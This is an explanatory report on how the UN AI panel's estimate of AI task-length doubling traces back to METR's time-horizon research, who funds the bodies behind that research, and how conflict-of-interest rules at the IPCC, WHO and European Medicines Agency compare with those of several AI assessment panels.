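Even a carefully published measurement can be distorted before it reaches a minister. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited "one study" finding that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading AI systems can accomplish doubles every four to seven months. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, replaced task length with "task complexity" and did not mention software. UN News, the UN's own news service, also wrote of the complexity of tasks.

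Over two years, tasks become about 11 times longer if their length doubles every seven months, and 64 times longer if it doubles every four months.

The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, which shortens to 4.6 months from October 2024. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used measurements by METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

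*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest many hours. One task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total, and estimated the times for 21 others. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task.

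To summarise an agent's results, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The fit finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the agent's "time horizon", which is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of two hours succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent worked on them.

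Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found a doubling every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This is the panel's "seven months", and the "four" probably reflects the faster recent trend. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 days since 2023, and much of the change came from the choice of tasks. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest, although those tasks are needed to measure the newest models.

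METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders have rerun the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a doubling does not represent a fixed amount of progress.

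The trend is least informative about work that a computer can't mark automatically. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and that its human completion times are closest to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. In the January paper's predecessor, Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both kinds.

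Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, just below the UN panel's range, and reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a week. But METR's staff asked models to design evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

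METR relies on donations. Its supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the American commission. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free access among the group's conflicting incentives in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. Epoch AI's *Support us* page shows that its largest recent gift, $22.7 million in October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much research on AI risk.

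A steep curve supports the warnings of people who worry about losing control of AI, and it also helps AI companies advertise their products. That both groups benefit from it is no reason to think METR drew it wrongly, since anyone can download the data and check whether the curve should be flatter.

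## How conflicts of interest are declared and managed

Outsiders cannot rerun a panel's judgement as they can METR's analysis, so readers have to judge it partly by who sat on the panel, who paid them and what they stood to gain. A conflict of interest does not imply wrongdoing. Under the definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a university researcher who also works for a company has a conflict even if the job never affects what she writes.

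### Why independent experts are scarce

Companies build nearly all the notable AI models, but they produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 (about a quarter in the United States), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government can therefore easily find professors who study AI, but it will struggle to find people who have trained a frontier model and never worked for a company that sells one.

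Companies have also been publishing less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that company researchers have published fewer papers at five AI conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Stanford HAI counted six company papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A panel with no company staff probably misses more of the companies' research than it would have a few years ago.

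Many professors have ties to the industry too. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. They counted only funding that the papers acknowledged, so the true share is probably higher. They also cite an earlier study, which found that 59% of articles on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to these companies. That figure is much higher mainly because it counts any financial tie an author had, even if the company didn't fund the article.

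*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent count of researchers' industry ties, checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In about half, at least one author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Some of these ties are mild, since writing one paper with a company employee counts. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie, but those with six or more of these articles almost always did. If AI research is similar, a government that picks the most prominent experts will get more conflicts of interest than one that picks at random.

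Other experts earn their living or their reputation from warning about AI. They may run non-profits that campaign on the subject, sell training on it, as Gladstone does, or depend on foundations that pay for work on catastrophic risk. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, so the money can shape the field without anyone being dishonest or changing an opinion. The article is about companies, but a foundation concerned about human extinction could have the same effect by funding people who share its concern.

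### Disclosure, recusal, balance and separate funding

A panel member who advises a company that makes AI chips can disclose the work to her colleagues or the public and carry on as before, or she can recuse herself by leaving the room when the panel discusses chips. The organisers can balance the membership by adding people with other backgrounds and opinions. They can also fund the panel from a source with no stake in its findings or from a common pool, so that no single donor can threaten the panel.

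Balancing a panel's membership works best for differences of opinion, because a sceptic and a pessimist can point out flaws in each other's arguments. It works less well for financial interests, because members from rival AI companies may have opposing interests on competition policy but would all gain if the panel recommended subsidies for AI.

Recusal works well when a panel decides many separate questions, such as whether to approve each of several drugs. But an employee of a frontier AI company on a panel about frontier AI would have to leave for most of the meeting. Separate funding protects the panel from its donors' influence but doesn't address conflicts of interest from members' own shares.

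### The limits of disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and most of the research on its limits comes from medicine. The basic problem is that readers don't know how to use the information. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, a review of the evidence, points out that a declaration reveals only that bias is possible. A minister who learns that a panel member owns shares in an AI company can't tell whether to discount the member's advice slightly or ignore it.

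Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make advice worse. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes two ways this can happen. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel that disclosing the conflict entitles them to be less careful afterwards. The evidence for the second effect comes from experiments. A panel member whose colleagues read every draft probably has less room to exaggerate than a doctor giving a talk.

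A conflict-of-interest policy doesn't necessarily reduce conflicts. The American Psychiatric Association adopted one before it revised its manual of mental disorders. But *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reports that nearly 70% of the task force for the new edition had financial relationships with drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition.

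People also leave interests out of their declarations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties in 42% of the articles whose authors had declared no competing interests. They also compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. An outsider who checks a panel member's interests online will therefore miss a great deal.

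Declarations are still needed, since officials can't keep someone out of a discussion because of an interest they don't know about. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that most authors consider disclosure of non-financial conflicts necessary but not enough.

### The climate panel's confidential forms

The IPCC had published four major assessments before it adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. After critics found an error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 assessment, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures and recommended a policy in 2010. An IPCC task group considered the rules that international organisations apply to their salaried staff, but thought these would put off volunteer scientists. The IPCC adopted its own policy in May 2011 and the procedures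 for applying it that November.

The latest version of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) covers the panel's leaders, authors, review editors and scientific support staff. Before starting work, they each fill in a form declaring any jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and seats on the boards of advocacy groups, and they report any changes every year. The scientists who lead each working group assess its authors' forms and can refer difficult cases to a standing committee made up of the IPCC's executive committee and two lawyers from UN agencies. The people judging conflicts are therefore mostly senior scientists assessing their colleagues, though they may not consider their own cases.

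An IPCC author with a conflict of interest can sell the asset that causes it or stay out of the discussions it affects. If neither solves the problem, the author must leave, unless the committee decides that the author's contribution is unique and that it can manage the conflict. In that case, the committee must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Otherwise the disclosure forms stay confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

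The IPCC distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A conflict exists only where someone could make a "direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. A strongly held opinion is a bias, and the organisers deal with it by choosing authors who disagree. Under this definition, a scientist who has warned of extinction from AI for years has a bias, as does one who has ridiculed the idea, but neither has a conflict unless the report could affect their income.

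### The World Health Organization's declarations before meetings

The World Health Organization (WHO) asks every expert about past work for the tobacco industry because the industry has tried to influence the organization. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had taken payments from makers of flu drugs, and that the guidance had not mentioned this.

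Under WHO guidelines, experts who advise the organization in a personal capacity must submit a declaration of interests and a CV before they receive a formal invitation. Anyone who refuses can't take part. Officials consider interests from the previous four years. They treat shares worth more than $5,000 in one company, or consulting fees above $5,000 a year, as significant.

Officials then decide how far the expert may participate. For a minor interest, they usually let the expert take part fully and disclose the interest in the meeting and the final report. For a larger one, they can keep the expert out of part of the meeting or the decisions and disclose the interest publicly, or they can exclude the expert altogether. The chair and most of the members should have no conflict. Company representatives may attend to present their employer's views, but they do not count as experts.

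The WHO keeps the declaration forms confidential but publishes a summary, such as "significant shareholding" in a named company. It also publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members and gives the public at least two weeks to report interests the members left out. This is a sensible response to incomplete declarations, and it takes little effort. The WHO staff manual is less strict about disclosure, because it lets the Director-General decide whether publishing an interest would be best for the organisation.

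### The European Medicines Agency's public register

The European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs for the European Union, so a company can gain or lose a great deal from one committee's opinion. Of the three bodies, it has the strictest rules and publishes the most. Its experts have had to declare their interests since it opened in 1995, and it adopted its first full policy in 2004. The agency puts every expert's declaration and CV on its website and screens committee members before they take their seats. The agency's *Handling competing interests* also describes a procedure for dealing with false or incomplete declarations, and annual reports on how well the rules work.

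WHO officials weigh each case, whereas the medicines agency uses a fixed table that matches types of interest to roles. These are some of the entries in the policy that the European Medicines Agency (2024) adopted in December 2024:

| Interest in a drug company | Committee member | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or shares | May not serve | May not serve |
| Job that ended less than three years ago | May not work on that company's drugs | May not serve |
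| Shares already sold | No restriction | No restriction |
| Company grant to the person's institution | No restriction | Steps aside for that company's drugs |
| Close relative with a job or shares there | May not work on that company's drugs | Steps aside for that company's drugs |

Members who merely intend to take a job with a drug company must tell the agency, which stops their agency work from that day. If the agency needs knowledge that only a conflicted person has, it can invite that person as an "expert witness", who gives evidence and answers questions but takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions.

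The European Medicines Agency tightened its conflict-of-interest rules after judgments by the EU's Court of Justice, according to its *Handling conflict of interests*. An expert with a current interest in one drug must now also stay out of work on rival drugs for the same condition. The rules also treat a hospital or university unit that makes medicines much like a company.

EFA (2025), a patients' organisation, warned that these strict new rules could exclude patient representatives who had also advised companies, and that there were already few such people. People who have trained frontier models are also scarce, so an AI panel that copied the table would have more trouble replacing excluded experts than a panel on a common disease would.

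### A panel member with shares in an AI company

Helen Marsh, a hypothetical computer science professor, owns $40,000 of shares in a company that builds frontier models. A government invites her to help write a report on whether developers' safeguards work.

| | Climate panel's rules | WHO's rules | Medicines agency's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| May she serve? | Yes, if she sells the shares or can stay out of the affected parts | Probably, but not when the panel agrees its conclusions | No, except as a witness |
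| May she chair? | Only if she resolves the conflict | No | No |
| Will the public know? | Only if she keeps the shares and serves by special exception | Yes, in the report | Yes, on the website |
| What if she sold the shares last month? | No conflict | Officials would probably still consider them | No restriction |

The IPCC sets no minimum value for shares, so two sets of officials could judge her $40,000 differently. Recusal would also be difficult because the whole report concerns her company's business. She would probably have to sell her shares, which may be impossible if the company is private and limits who can buy them. If she owned the shares only through a broad investment fund managed by someone else, neither the IPCC nor the medicines agency would ask her to declare them.

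Organizations differ in how they treat an expert who has no shares in a company but worked there until last year. The IPCC considers only current interests, so she could probably serve without restriction. The WHO would consider her old job because it looks back four years. The medicines agency would keep her from working on that company's products for three years and would not let her chair a committee. These differences matter for AI because many of the best-informed outsiders have recently left AI companies.

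Suppose instead that she ran a non-profit that campaigned to halt AI development. The medicines agency's table covers companies and research organisations, so it would probably not restrict her. The IPCC would ask her to disclose the role but might well consider it a bias rather than a conflict of interest. Only the WHO's guidelines directly address this case. They treat leading an organisation with a fixed public position as an interest that officials may have to manage. All three sets of rules would let her buy shares after the report came out.

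### How the AI assessments compare

If the AI panels had applied the medicines agency's ban on current jobs and shares, the UN panel would have lost four of its 40 members, the French commission at least four of its 15, and the American commission at least five of its 15. Under the expert-witness rule, the panels could still have used much of the excluded members' knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* already does something similar: companies can review its drafts but not write them.

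The ban on shareholders would have kept Cédric O off the French commission. Published declarations would have disclosed many of Eric Schmidt's investments before journalists did. None of the three bodies' rules clearly covers Mark Beall's super PAC if he planned it after finishing Gladstone's report, because those rules deal mainly with interests that exist while an expert is serving.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) quotes a draft of the UN resolution that would have required experts to fully disclose any "financial, professional, and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". The paper's own proposal for the main expert committee was stricter, but would still have let former company employees serve. The panel's first report did not include the disclosures described in the draft, and Tucker and colleagues recommend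 that the panel be as open as the medicines agency. The panel already names its members' employers, so also listing their shares, grants and consulting work would be a modest addition.

In the table, "unclear" means that the assessment contains no rule, though one may exist elsewhere, for instance in a contract or a staff handbook.

| Assessment | Declarations required | Declarations published | Recusal rule | Funding disclosed |
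|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | Yes, to the government | No | Yes, criminal law on financial conflicts | Yes, $10 million of public money |
| Gladstone AI report | Unclear | No; the firm denied having outside funding | Unclear | Yes, a $250,000 contract |
| Britain's in-house assessments | Yes, under general civil service rules | Unclear | Yes, under general civil service rules | Yes, public money |
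| French AI commission | None mentioned | No | None mentioned | Public body; amount unclear |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Openness is a stated principle | Affiliations only | Unclear | Britain named; £720,000 contract with Mila published |
| California frontier AI report | None mentioned | Affiliations only | None mentioned | Unclear |
| UN scientific panel on AI | In the draft resolution | Employers only | None published | Donors named, without amounts |
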